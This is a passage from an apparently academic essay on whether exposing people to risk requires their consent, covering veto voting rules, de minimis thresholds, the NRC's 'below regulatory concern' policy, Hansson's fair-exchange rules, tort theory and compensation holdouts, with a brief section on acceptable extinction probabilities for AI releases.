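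When members can vote yes, vote no or veto, a doubtful member can vote no instead of vetoing, and the majority count combines everyone's evidence. Members who are sure to lose from the proposal use the veto. The others can ignore these members when deciding how to vote, because their own votes matter only if nobody vetoes.

Bouton and colleagues prove that this rule does at least as well as both unanimity and majority rule, and strictly better than at least one of them, whatever the mix of members and the quality of their evidence. They also show that switching from unanimity to this rule makes no member worse off in expectation, even once members know their own interests and evidence. The rule's advantage over unanimity disappears when one piece of bad news is reliable enough that it should settle the matter alone.

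The same economists tested the rule on students in Bonn. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) compared several voting rules over 48 sessions of 18 people each. In each round a computer secretly picked a red jar or a blue jar, and each member of a group of nine privately saw one ball drawn from it. The group then voted on which jar it was, and its members earned more if the group chose correctly. Red was the default, so under unanimity the group chose blue only if all nine voted blue.

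When 70% of the balls in each jar matched its colour, groups chose the wrong jar 38.3% of the time under unanimity, 12.7% under majority rule with a veto, and 12.3% under simple majority rule. Nearly all the errors under unanimity were failures to choose blue. In a simulation based on the students' actual votes, groups that saw five blue balls and four red ones chose blue only 4% of the time, even though the evidence favoured it. Students who saw a red ball blocked blue 47% of the time, about twice as often as the theory predicted. When they could vote against blue without vetoing it, they used the veto only 2.3% of the time.

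In another setting, the economists filled the jars so that a single red ball was decisive evidence for red. Groups made mistakes 13.3% of the time under the veto rule and 10.0% under unanimity, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students could not talk before voting, and Bouton and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which discussion greatly reduced the effect of the voting rule. The gap between the two rules might therefore be smaller in a town meeting, where people can talk first.

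Under the new rule, a neighbour of the plant who merely suspects that the owners have underestimated the risk could vote no without stopping the whole project. This helps if many refusals come from uncertainty. But a neighbour who understands the risk and does not want it will still use the veto. If one neighbour in a thousand does so, the chance that nobody vetoes is again about 4.5 in 100,000. In the model, such a veto counts as a success, because the economists define a good reform as one that leaves nobody worse off. Someone who thinks that 9,990 willing neighbours should sometimes prevail over ten unwilling ones will reject that definition, and therefore the proof that the veto rule is better than a simple majority.

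## Can small risks be exempted from consent?

The ten neighbours who refuse can stop the plant only if its owners need their consent. The owners may not need it, because the plant would give each neighbour only a one-in-a-million chance of death a year. If only larger risks require consent, the owners can build the plant and people can make toast without asking anyone, but radiation experiments still require the subjects' consent.

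A de minimis threshold is a level of risk so low that imposing it needs no consent. The name comes from the Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Writers on risk usually define the threshold instead as a level below which one may ignore a risk. They also disagree about what to measure. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) contrast the philosopher Martin Peterson, who uses only the probability of harm, with the risk analyst Joseph Fiksel, who multiplies probability by severity. Suppose a dam has a one-in-ten-million chance of bursting and killing 1,000 people. The dam is exempt under a probability threshold of one in a million. But multiplying by severity makes its risk equivalent to a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing one person, which is 100 times a threshold set at a one-in-a-million chance of one death.

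Regulators commonly use a threshold of one in 100,000 or one in a million, but these figures mean little without a period of time. The US Food and Drug Administration's limit for cancer-causing residues of animal drugs in food is one in a million over a lifetime. The Environmental Protection Agency chose one in 100,000, also over a lifetime, for a 1990 rule on hazardous waste. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a risk of death as broadly acceptable below about one in a million *per year*, which comes to about 1 in 14,000 over seventy years. The risk from the plant is right at the British threshold, but living beside it for fifty years adds up to a risk of 1 in 20,000, which is far above the American limit for food.

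### Below regulatory concern

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried to set a general threshold of this kind. In 1985 Congress told it to create a procedure for exempting waste with so little radioactivity that it was "below regulatory concern". The NRC issued a policy statement in 1986 on how companies could apply. A much broader statement (NRC 1990) extended the idea to consumer products, recycled equipment, and the land and buildings of former nuclear sites. The NRC argued that strictly controlling every trace of radioactivity would waste money and attention that could reduce larger risks. Smoke detectors, for example, contain a little radioactive material, and people were already buying them without a licence.

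The new policy set two limits on the dose to an individual, 10 millirem a year for some practices and 1 millirem a year for others, such as consumer products. (Americans receive roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) It also set a limit of 1,000 person-rem a year on each practice's collective dose, which is the sum of everyone's doses. The limits were to be major factors in the decision on each case, but did not settle it by themselves.

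The NRC estimated at the time that every 10,000 person-rem would cause about five deaths. At that rate, 10 millirem a year gives a person a 1-in-200,000 chance of death each year, or about 1 in 2,900 over seventy years. Even the stricter limit of 1 millirem allows a lifetime risk of about 1 in 29,000, which is 35 times the standard for drug residues in food. A practice that used up its whole collective limit would kill one person every two years on average.

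The collective limit also had a gap, because companies did not have to count individual doses below 0.1 millirem a year. A product that gave nearly that much to each of the 250 million Americans then alive would have had an official collective dose of zero. The true total would have been close to 25,000 person-rem a year, which corresponds to about twelve deaths.

Some NRC staff thought the limits too high. An NRC document index records that in September 1988 the office responsible for nuclear materials rejected a limit of 10 millirem but accepted 1. Some states wanted to set their own standards and feared that the policy would undermine their efforts to develop new disposal sites. Environmental groups campaigned against it, and several states passed laws to keep control of the exempted waste. The NRC suspended the policy indefinitely in 1991. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 revoked both statements,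 and the NRC formally withdrew them in August 1993 (NRC 1993).

The NRC argued that the policy made the best use of a regulator's time, and it may have been right. But that doesn't settle whether people may refuse to be exposed to something the agency doesn't inspect. With a threshold, a company doesn't have to ask for consent to each exposure, but the public can object to the threshold too, as it did to the NRC's.

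### A right against high risks only

Philosophers have looked for a threshold in the right not to be endangered. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Judith Jarvis Thomson considers but ultimately rejects the idea that people have a right only against high risks. The idea is appealing because making toast would then infringe nobody's rights, which avoids the "cheapening of rights" problem. Smith refers to Fei Song's work on high-level risks for this problem.

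McCarthy thinks a threshold between high and low risks is unnecessary, since on his view trivial reasons are already enough to justify trivial risks. He also gives a case in which a threshold leads to a bad result. A man wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour bears a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each bear a one-in-a-million risk. With a threshold between these two risks, using the pond infringes a right and using the river does not. But using the river causes one death on average, 100,000 times as many as using the pond.

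Another problem for exempting small risks is Smith's example of a shooter who picks one of 100,000 six-shot revolvers at random, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. Only one of the revolvers is loaded, with a single bullet, so the stranger's risk is 1 in 600,000. That is below many thresholds, yet anyone may use force to stop the shooter. McCarthy explains this by saying that the shooter intends to impose the risk, whereas someone making toast only foresees it. Smith replies with the case of a man whose toaster is broken, and who does the same thing as the shooter because a bystander has promised him a slice of toast. This man has no interest in endangering anyone, but he is hardly any better than the original shooter.

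Smith's own solution replaces probability with normalcy. If the gun goes off, nobody needs a special explanation, because one of the revolvers was loaded. If making toast burns down a house, something must have gone wrong with the toaster or the wiring. Normalcy separates these two cases, but it might not exempt the plant, because a rare death from breathing its smoke might need no special explanation either.

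Steigleder also sets no numerical threshold. He generally permits risks of moderate, temporary harm that will probably not occur, and risks of damage that the agent can and will make good. For example, one may drink coffee over a borrowed book, but not if it is a first edition inscribed to the owner's grandfather. He also permits some risks of death to individuals if the agent can control those risks, so an attentive driver does not need pedestrians' consent.

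One car's exhaust fumes have no noticeable effect on health, but the fumes of many cars do, and no driver can control that. Steigleder classes such risks as forbidden without a special justification, and leaves governments to regulate them. The plant's smoke would probably belong in this class too, as would anything that could harm a great many people at once, even if it seems to be under control.

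The threshold therefore has no settled basis. In *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Sune Holm finds serious practical difficulties both in setting a threshold and in the alternative of paying compensation. He concludes that the paralysis problem looks fatal to a right against risk unless someone can adequately explain where the threshold lies.

### Where would the line go?

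Nozick doubted that anyone could justify a threshold below which risks need no consent. He considered basing the threshold on expected harm, so that a worse harm would violate rights at a lower probability. But he pointed out that in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If there is no minimum for certain harms, it is hard to see what would justify one for uncertain harms.

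Some proposals look for a natural threshold below which risks need no consent. One exempts artificial risks that are no larger than natural risks of the same type. But some natural risks are serious, such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, and some artificial risks have no natural counterpart. Another proposal exempts any risk whose effects science could not detect. Lundgren and Stefánsson repeat an argument of Hansson's against this. Suppose three substances each cause a different fatal disease in five of every 1,000 people exposed. The first disease is otherwise unknown, so doctors can identify the victims. The second already kills ten in 1,000, so doctors can detect the extra deaths but can't tell which ones the substance caused. The third already kills 100 in 1,000, so the extra five are lost in random variation. The three substances are equally deadly, so a risk isn't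 trivial just because its effects can't be detected.

The remaining problem is where to set the threshold. Peterson asks why one should ignore a lifetime risk of one in a million but not one that is 0.001% larger. He answers that the threshold is vague. There is no exact height at which people become tall, but some people clearly are. Similarly, experts can disagree about whether a risk of one in a million is negligible and still agree that one in a trillion is.

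This deals with the demand for an exact number, but Nozick also wanted a principle. The best candidate is probably McCarthy's, that the duty to seek consent lapses when asking would be too burdensome. It would be absurd to spend an hour consulting the neighbours about a one-in-billions risk from toast. But on this principle the threshold varies with the activity. Asking 10,000 people about a plant that will run for fifty years is easy compared with asking them about every slice of toast, so the plant should need permission at a lower level of risk.

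### Many small risks

Even a well-chosen threshold can exempt small risks that add up to a large one. Suppose 1,000 plants surround a town, and each gives every resident a one-in-a-million chance of death a year. Together they give each resident about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, or nearly 5% over fifty years. If the threshold is one in a million a year, every plant is exempt, and the residents can be exposed to the combined risk without their consent.

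Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows that a probability threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. He argues against theories on which some acts are wrong however much good they do, such as Elizabeth Anscombe's view that one must never knowingly punish an innocent person. Such a theory needs a rule for acts that only might be of the forbidden kind. If it forbids any risk of punishing an innocent person, nobody may punish anyone, because no court is ever certain. If it forbids punishment only when the defendant is certain to be innocent, the prohibition never applies. If it sets a threshold in between, a judge may be permitted to convict each of two defendants but forbidden to convict both, because the chance that at least one of them is innocent is higher than the chance for either alone and can exceed the threshold.

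A consent requirement with a threshold has the same structure if no benefit can override it. Suppose the limit is one in a million a year, and the plant's owners plan two chimneys that would each give a neighbour a risk of 0.7 in a million. Each chimney is exempt, but together they give the neighbour a risk of 1.4 in a million, which is over the limit. This conflicts with a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which says that if each of two acts is permissible whether or not you do the other, you may do both. Huemer also discusses prohibiting only intended harms, but that would not protect the neighbours, because the owners don't intend to harm anybody.

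A defender of thresholds can reply that whether the second chimney is permissible always depended on the first, because the limit applies to the owners' total and the first chimney uses up most of it. This makes the view consistent, but it means that even a very small risk can require consent. McCarthy uses one in ten million as an illustrative risk of death from driving past someone. If Anna's limit is one in a million a year, she may drive past Bo ten times in a year, but she needs his consent for the eleventh trip.

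### Per act, per source or per person

The reply to Huemer changes what the limit applies to, and there are several options.

| What the limit applies to | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each act | One very dangerous act | A dangerous activity made up of many small acts |
| Each source | All the smoke from one plant | A thousand plants around one town |
| Each person's total exposure | The thousand plants together | A tiny risk to an enormous number of people |
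| Expected deaths among everyone | The chemical in the river | A heavy risk to one person |

A limit per act is the easiest to evade, because a company can split a project into many acts. A limit per source prevents that, though the company could still split the plant between two firms. Only a limit on each person's total risk protects the residents of the town with a thousand plants, but somebody then has to share the allowance among the plants. If the allowance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the first hundred plants use all of it. The next plant then faces the residents' vetoes only because it came later, though it is no more dangerous than the others.

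The last row is needed because limiting each person's risk is not enough. The river counts as harmless under every individual measure. The NRC set limits on both individual and collective doses for this reason, but the collective limit was ineffective because companies didn't have to count the smallest doses.

### Exempt from consent, or beneath notice?

Lundgren and Stefánsson think a theory of how to decide should not use thresholds at all. They argue that a sensible threshold must depend on the number of people at risk. Even a one-in-a-trillion risk of death would kill 100 million people on average in a world of 10²⁰ people. But it is then hard to decide which people to count. Suppose 1,000 towns of 10,000 people are each considering a water additive that gives each person a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of death. Each council expects 0.01 deaths and calls the risk trivial. If all the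 towns add it, ten people die on average, and at least one death is almost certain.

Applied locally, the principle ignores deaths that are practically certain, so a regulator should apply it to the whole population. But the population includes future people, who will also be exposed to chemicals that nobody has invented yet. No real regulator can work out the risk to all these people, and a threshold was meant to save effort.

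They have a simpler objection to ignoring small risks completely. A playground needs painting, and two paints are identical except that one has a tiny chance of giving cancer to a child with a rare condition. If this chance is below the threshold, the two paints count as equally good, which is clearly false. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, a reply to Smith, makes the same objection to thresholds based on normalcy. The safer paint is better whether the child's illness would be improbable or abnormal.

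The risk researchers Terje Aven and Seif have defended the principle as useful in practice. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) discusses their defence. For the veto problem, the more important reply is that a risk can be exempted from consent without being ignored. The school should buy the safer paint, but that doesn't give every parent a veto over the other paint. Lundgren and Stefánsson themselves distinguish between ignoring a risk and accepting it after weighing it up.

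A similar reply works for the water additive. No resident has a veto over a one-in-a-million risk, but somebody still has to decide whether the additive is worth ten lives. Consent would then protect individuals from heavy burdens, and public decisions would deal with the total harm, roughly as ordinary regulation already does.

### A one-in-a-million chance of extinction

Dividing the work this way is harder when the risk is that everyone dies. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks what probability of human extinction would be acceptable in releasing a new AI model. At one in a million, each person's risk would be no greater than the plant's neighbours bear in a year, but the expected number of deaths among eight billion people would be 8,000. Reducing that to half a death, the amount the NRC's collective limit allowed a practice each year, would require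 a probability of about 1 in 16 billion.

A threshold for individual risk also leaves out part of what each person stands to lose. A neighbour killed by the plant is survived by a family and a town, but people who die in an extinction also lose their children and everything they hoped would outlast them. The same probability of death is therefore a greater burden when the death would be part of an extinction.

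Häggström does not treat the figure of 8,000 as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to strange conclusions. In Pascal's Wager, for example, the slightest chance of infinite happiness outweighs everything else. If one also counts the 10¹⁶ people who the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates could live on Earth in future, a one-in-a-million risk means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. Häggström considers this step impractical and unnecessary, since the people alive now are reason enough for caution. One in a million is also not an unusually small probability for regulators, who take it seriously when the danger is a drug residue in meat.

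Setting a limit has a precedent. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, though they called for more work in a later report. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped if the probability had been above about three in a million. Some 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so that limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system, but that calculation would not establish how high a probability is tolerable.

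### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, gave a much higher number in February 2023. In *Should GPT exist?*, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions, and wrote that his own might be as high as 0.02. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a probability of 0.02 would mean 160 million expected deaths.

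Some readers took the 2% for an estimate of the danger. Aaronson explained the next month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, that it was the risk he would accept. He has since become more worried, and in 2025 he wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that governments needed to be more cautious about AI.

Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every competitor's. If each release independently has a 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving 35 of them is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, so extinction is more likely than not. This is the same problem as with the thousand plants, but far fewer sources are enough to make disaster likely.

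The risks from different releases may not be independent. If the main doubt is whether a certain kind of AI is dangerous at all, surviving ten releases is some evidence that the eleventh is safe. That evidence is weaker if each model is much more capable than the last. A safer approach is to apply the 2% limit to all releases together. If 35 releases share it equally, each can carry a risk of about 1 in 1,730. But nobody knows in advance how many releases there will be, and the companies would have to agree on how to divide the 2%.

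Even then, 2% is the risk Aaronson would accept in a bargain he finds attractive. Someone who cares less about the answers might accept only a one-in-a-billion risk, or none. If everyone must consent, the limit is the lowest Faust parameter of anyone alive.

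## Can fair exchange of risks replace consent?

A threshold exempts only small risks, and many risks worth taking are larger. Hansson's own answer to the veto problem is that people may endanger each other without asking, whatever the size of the risk, provided that everyone gains from the arrangement and shares fairly in the gains. Bo never agreed to Anna's driving, but in return the same arrangement lets him heat his house with coal.

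### A right that can lose

Hansson starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something weightier overrides it. He calls the question of what can override this right the exemption problem.

An overridden right still leaves obligations behind. If I break a promise to meet you because I have to drive a stranger to hospital, I do the right thing, but I still owe you a phone call. In *Rights, risks, and residual obligations*, Hansson and Peterson (2001) use such obligations to soften the conflict between people's right against risk and the rights of industries to carry on risky activities. Even if a plant's owners are permitted to open it, they might still owe the neighbours honest information about the smoke and continuing efforts to reduce it.

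McCarthy also thinks the right can be overridden, but he allows enough good to anybody to override it. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, is stricter and holds that, except in exceptional cases, only the interest of the person who holds the right can override it. He points out that mainstream economists already respect persons in this way. They hesitate to call a change an improvement if anyone loses by it, so they won't endorse taking money from the rich to help a poor woman if the rich object. Risk analysts, however, let the same rich people endanger her against her will if they gain enough from it.

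### Five rules

Hansson works towards a criterion through five rules. Rule 1, which restates the collectivist principle, allows one person to expose another to a risk if a benefit outweighs it, whoever receives the benefit. It would let the plant's owners send smoke into the house of Karin, the retired neighbour who buys nothing the plant makes, so that strangers can have cheaper goods. Hansson rejects the rule because it lets other people exploit her.

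Rule 2 protects Karin by requiring that the benefit be her own. But a resident of Stockholm gains nothing when a stranger drives to work, and the trip slightly raises her chance of an accident or of a disease caused by air pollution. The strangers gain nothing from her driving either. Rule 2 therefore forbids all of this driving, along with almost every other use of technology, even if nobody complains.

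As an exception, rule 3 permits a risk that brings a person no benefit by itself if it belongs to a system in which several people bear the same risk and that person gains from the system on balance. Drivers endanger each other in much the same way, and each would presumably rather live with that danger than give up driving. But rule 3 covers only exchanges of the same kind of risk, or in Hansson's phrase, apples for apples. It can't justify trading Anna's exhaust fumes for Bo's coal smoke if Anna has electric heating and Bo has no car.

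Most exchanges of risk in a modern economy are of this second sort, and the parties rarely know each other. Hansson imagines a factory in your neighbourhood that makes product A, which you don't use, and whose emissions slightly endanger your health. Another factory, far away, makes product B, which you do use. One of its neighbours uses A but not B. Each of you bears a risk that benefits the other, though neither factory on its own is worth the risk to the person living next to it. Rule 4 permits this exchange because it requires only that a risk be part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Karin's case looks different under this rule, because her heart pills may come from a factory in another town, where people breathe its fumes and buy what her local plant makes.

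Rule 4 still permits too much. Hansson describes a society with two classes of workers. The higher class leads a protected life, while the lower class does all the dangerous work and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. Rule 4 allows this arrangement because everyone gains from it.

The same thing can happen with plants. Suppose a country has 100 towns of 10,000 people and needs 100 plants. Each plant exposes every resident of its town to a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. Together, the plants produce goods worth $1,100 a year to each person. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the risk from one plant costs each resident of its town $10 a year.

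| Arrangement | Yearly risk in the most exposed town | Net gain per person there | Net gain per person elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plants | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| One plant in each town | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,090 | $1,090 |
| All 100 plants around one town | 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $1,100 |

Both ways of placing the plants kill one person a year on average, and both leave everyone better off than they would be with no plants, so rule 4 allows either. Most people would say the residents of the town with all the plants still have a complaint.

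Rule 5 permits exposing someone to a risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". She can therefore demand that the system benefit her and that she get a fair share of its gains. Hansson calls this a preliminary proposal that needs further specification.

No existing society is fully equitable, so rule 5, taken literally, might forbid nearly every risk. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Hansson no longer requires the social practice to be fair already, as long as it persistently seeks justice. But he adds two conditions. The person exposed must in fact accept the practice by making use of its advantages, and she must have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in her position could have without destroying the benefits that justify the risk.

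### Reciprocal risks in court

The American legal scholar George Fletcher had used a similar idea three decades earlier to explain when people must pay for accidents. Fletcher (1972) argues in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* that victims can claim compensation for injuries from nonreciprocal risks, meaning risks that are greater than those the victims impose on the injurer and different in kind. An airline must pay if its plane crashes into a house, because houses don't endanger planes. Two planes in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so if they collide, neither owner owes the other anything unless one was negligent.

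Fletcher reads several old cases this way. In the nineteenth-century English case *Rylands v. Fletcher*, water from a new reservoir broke into an abandoned shaft and flooded the neighbour's coal mine. The landowner had to pay, though he was not personally at fault. Fletcher thinks he should not have had to pay if the neighbour had been running reservoirs too. In a 1910 Minnesota case, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock during a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage. The court agreed that he had acted reasonably but still made the shipowner pay. But if two sailors tie their ships to the same buoy, each accepts about as much danger as he creates.

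The underlying principle is that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Fletcher contrasts it with a rule of reasonableness, under which victims must bear their own losses whenever the risk did more good than harm overall. He later called the first approach Kantian and the second utilitarian in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986).

Karin sends no smoke to the plant's owners, so under Fletcher's rule they must pay if their smoke makes her ill, however carefully they run the plant. But she can't have the plant closed. Fletcher says that unequal risk does not entitle the victim to an injunction, because society may often need some people to bear more risk than others. His rule determines who pays after an injury, whereas Hansson's determines whether the owners may create the risk at all.

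Hurd (2003) argues in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* that Fletcher's theory is unstable. If the unfairness lies in unequal security, Karin suffers it from the day the plant opens, and an illness twenty years later does not add to it. The theory would then imply a tax on risk, $100,000 a year for the plant, rather than damages for harm. This seems right as a criticism of a theory of accident law, but it is less of a problem for Hansson, who is asking about the risk itself.

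Hurd also observes that a risk can be reciprocal and still not worth running. If everyone speeds on California's freeways, nobody imposes an unusual risk on anyone, so Fletcher's rule doesn't rule it out. Hansson's rules handle this case better because they require each driver to gain from the system. If the added danger outweighs the time saved, universal speeding fails even rule 3.

Gregory Keating, another American legal scholar, moved the theory closer to Hansson's by counting benefits as well as risks. *Distributive and Corrective Justice* (Keating 2000) argues that accident law should focus more on apportioning the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly. In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, he also argues that it is fair to make businesses pay for the accidents their activities cause, an issue most theorists had treated as a matter of economics. On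 this view, the people who benefit from the smoke, including the plant's customers, should bear its costs. The customers do so through higher prices.

In *Tort Law without Interpersonal Justice*, Papayannis objects that Keating's account of strict liability (liability without fault) leaves businesses with a duty to pay but no duty not to harm. Karin might well share the objection. If the smoke gives her a fatal disease, she will probably think the owners have wronged her, not just that they owe her money.

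### Who decides whether she gains?

Suppose Karin says the system does not work to her advantage, because she would rather have clean air and fewer goods. If her opinion settles the matter, rule 5 forbids the plant and she regains her veto, which is now broader because she can reject the whole system of exchange. If somebody else's opinion settles it, the owners can expose her against her will once an expert certifies that she is better off.

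Whether an exchange of risks is to someone's advantage may be a matter of fact that no one's opinion settles, and Karin may not know where her pills come from. But a patient can be wrong about a treatment and still have the right to decide whether to have it. Some disagreements would also remain even if everyone knew all the facts. For example, the people who opposed "games-antennas" knew what the antennas were for and didn't want it.

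In his later version, Hansson infers acceptance from what people do. Karin takes the pills and rides the bus, so she accepts the system, whatever she says about it. This has an advantage over asking her, because she can't refuse the risks as a bargaining move while keeping the goods. Fletcher similarly describes people who endanger others as waiving some of their own security. But some goods are nearly impossible to do without. If Karin takes the only pills that will keep her alive, she shows that she prefers them to dying, which is very weak evidence about whether she finds the terms fair.

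*Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* sensibly limits when consent can be inferred from conduct. People can be said to have consented to a systemic risk if the risk is well understood and their society's background conditions are fully just. If the conditions are unjust, the first duty is to fix them. The inference is therefore least reliable for people like Hansson's lower class, who most need protection.

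The remaining reply is to give Karin some influence without giving her the final say. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), a paper on automated cars, uses Hansson's distinction between three roles in any decision about risk: those exposed, those who benefit and those who decide. The plant's owners benefit and decide, while Karin is only exposed, which is a good reason not to let the owners judge what is to her advantage. She could, for example, have a seat on a board that sets the emission limits. This fits the condition in *The Ethics of Risk*, which allows everyone equal influence but no veto, because vetoes would destroy the benefits. I think this is the best of the three replies, but Karin would still have to breathe the smoke if the board voted against her.

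### Better off than what?

Whether an arrangement is to someone's advantage depends on which default one compares it with. The residents surrounded by 100 plants gain $100 a year compared with having no plants, but they lose $990 compared with having one plant in each town.

Hansson's two-class example uses life outside society as the default, and almost any society looks good by comparison. At the other extreme, one could compare the society as it is with the same society minus one plant, which amounts to applying rule 2 again. Karin would be better off without her local plant, so the plant fails this test, but so does nearly every car trip a stranger takes.

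A more plausible default is some fairer arrangement that the society could have chosen. Cai (2022), in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing*, points out that many common risks are by-products of a society's institutional choices. If a country built motorways when it could have built railways, the deaths on the motorways result partly from that choice, and a comparison that leaves out the railways is incomplete. But if the default is already the fair arrangement, the two halves of rule 5 become the same test. It seems better to keep them separate. Advantage over a low default would then be the minimum, and fairness would be judged by comparison with workable alternatives. The rule would depend mostly on the meaning of "equitable", which Hansson leaves largely open.

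Whether an exchange of risks is fair also depends on how much we include in the system. The benefits of a system justify a particular risk only if the system could not drop that risk and keep the benefits. Suppose the owners decline to fit a cheap filter and, when Karin complains, remind her of sewers, antibiotics and everything else she owes to a society that tolerates risk. She can answer that society could still provide these benefits if the owners fitted the filter.

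The benefits also have to be real. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes Hansson that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits", and asks developers to identify who will actually benefit from a system. Jobs that the plant's owners only hope to create should count for little against the smoke Karin already breathes.

### People outside the exchange

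Some people bear risks but impose hardly any. A review in the online law journal Jotwell of a book by the legal philosopher John Oberdiek mentions people who walk but never drive. Young children and the bedridden are in the same position. Under Fletcher's rule, drivers impose a nonreciprocal risk on them and would seem to owe them damages even for an accident that was nobody's fault.

Hansson's last two rules handle these cases better, because they don't require a person to endanger anyone. A bedridden man benefits from ambulances and delivery vans, and it would be odd to say that he has a complaint about traffic because he can't endanger others by driving. Whether he has a complaint depends on whether he gets a fair return.

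Fair exchange is harder to apply to people who don't want what they get in return. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a busy flight path. Each person in his position has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of a severe injury from falling aircraft parts, so among ten million such people, about ten injuries are likely. Jeb might benefit indirectly from aviation, for example through medicines that arrive by air, but he may not use those either. If he stays out of the system entirely, then on Hansson's later version he has not accepted it by using its advantages, so exposing him to the risk fails the test and he has a veto over aviation.

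A defender could drop the requirement that Jeb himself gain. Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, judge an act by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They decide what is reasonable by comparing individual burdens one at a time, without adding them up. In the version that assesses burdens in advance, Jeb's burden is a one-in-a-million risk, which is smaller than a traveller's burden of losing air travel for life, so Jeb can't reasonably reject the flights. This version removes Jeb's veto without summing everybody's convenience, though Endörfer criticises what it implies about compensating the injured. It also lets benefits to other people justify endangering Jeb, which Hansson's rules from the second onwards were meant to prevent.

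Hayenhjelm, in *What is a fair distribution of risk?*, suggests handling such cases in two steps. The first is to ask whether the activity is justified, given the size and spread of the risk. The second is to even out any extra risk to particular people through a combination of consent, precaution and compensation. For example, airlines could inspect their planes more often or avoid flying low over Jeb's farm. Consent is useful in the second step when there are few enough people to ask, but whether planes fly at all no longer depends on it.

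### Unlike risks

People who are willing to exchange risks still need a way to tell whether the exchange is fair. Two drivers impose the same kind of risk on each other, but if one drives a heavy SUV and the other a small hatchback, the hatchback driver faces more danger. The exchange is reciprocal if the activity is described as "driving", but not if it is described as "driving an SUV". *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* raises a similar problem for automated cars, which could keep different distances from different vehicles depending on how the two would fare in a crash. The paper does not condemn this, but maintains that it is a moral decision.

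Fletcher speaks of communities of risk. Keeping pets is reciprocal in the community as a whole, driving is reciprocal among drivers, and driving negligently might be reciprocal among negligent drivers. If the community is defined narrowly enough, almost any risk becomes reciprocal. The plant's owners could say that they belong to a community of manufacturers who all tolerate each other's smoke. Karin can answer that she doesn't manufacture anything, so the relevant community has to include everyone the smoke reaches.

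Comparing Anna's exhaust fumes with Bo's coal smoke requires a common measure, such as expected deaths or money. Risk analysts need one too, so this problem is not unique to Hansson. But they need only the totals, whereas rule 5 requires something like a separate tally of all the risks and benefits for each person. In practice, regulators would have to use group averages, which would obscure Karin's weak lungs or her dislike of consumer goods.

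Consent removes much of the need to calculate what risks and benefits are worth to each person. If Anna and Bo agree to a swap, nobody has to calculate what clean air is worth to Bo, because he has made the comparison himself. If his agreement isn't required, somebody else has to make the comparison for him.

### Justification without permission

Fair exchange keeps an important part of consent's appeal, because it requires a justification for exposing each person to risk. A risk analyst need only show that the total benefits outweigh the harm from the smoke. Under rule 5, the owners must show why it is acceptable that *Karin* breathes it, and they can't do that by pointing to how much other people gain. The rule also makes it very hard to justify pushing the repairman into the machine room, since a fair share of society's benefits is poor compensation for a 90% chance of death.

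But a patient doesn't have to show that a treatment is a bad deal before refusing it. The Jehovah's Witness may turn down a transfusion that doctors rightly consider well worth the risk, for reasons the doctors don't share. Under rule 5, Karin's refusal matters only as evidence that something is wrong with the terms. If she admits that she gains from the system and that her share is fair but still refuses, the owners may open the plant.

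## Can compensation replace consent?

The plant's owners could offer Karin money instead of telling her that she already gains from the system. If everyone who dislikes a risk has a price, the owners of a sufficiently valuable project can pay them all and still make a profit. Economists call a version of this idea the Coase theorem, which says that if bargaining costs nothing, people will reach the efficient outcome whoever starts with the right to decide. A consent requirement would then block only projects that do more harm than good. But someone who would gladly take the money may still refuse in the hope of getting more.

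### Holding out for more

Suppose a project is worth $1,000,000 to its owners and costs each of 100 neighbours $5,000 in smoke, noise and danger. The total cost is $500,000, which leaves $500,000 to share. The owners could pay each neighbour $7,500 and keep $250,000, and everybody would gain. But if each neighbour demands $10,001, the owners would have to pay $1,000,100, which is $100 more than the project is worth to them, and the project fails.

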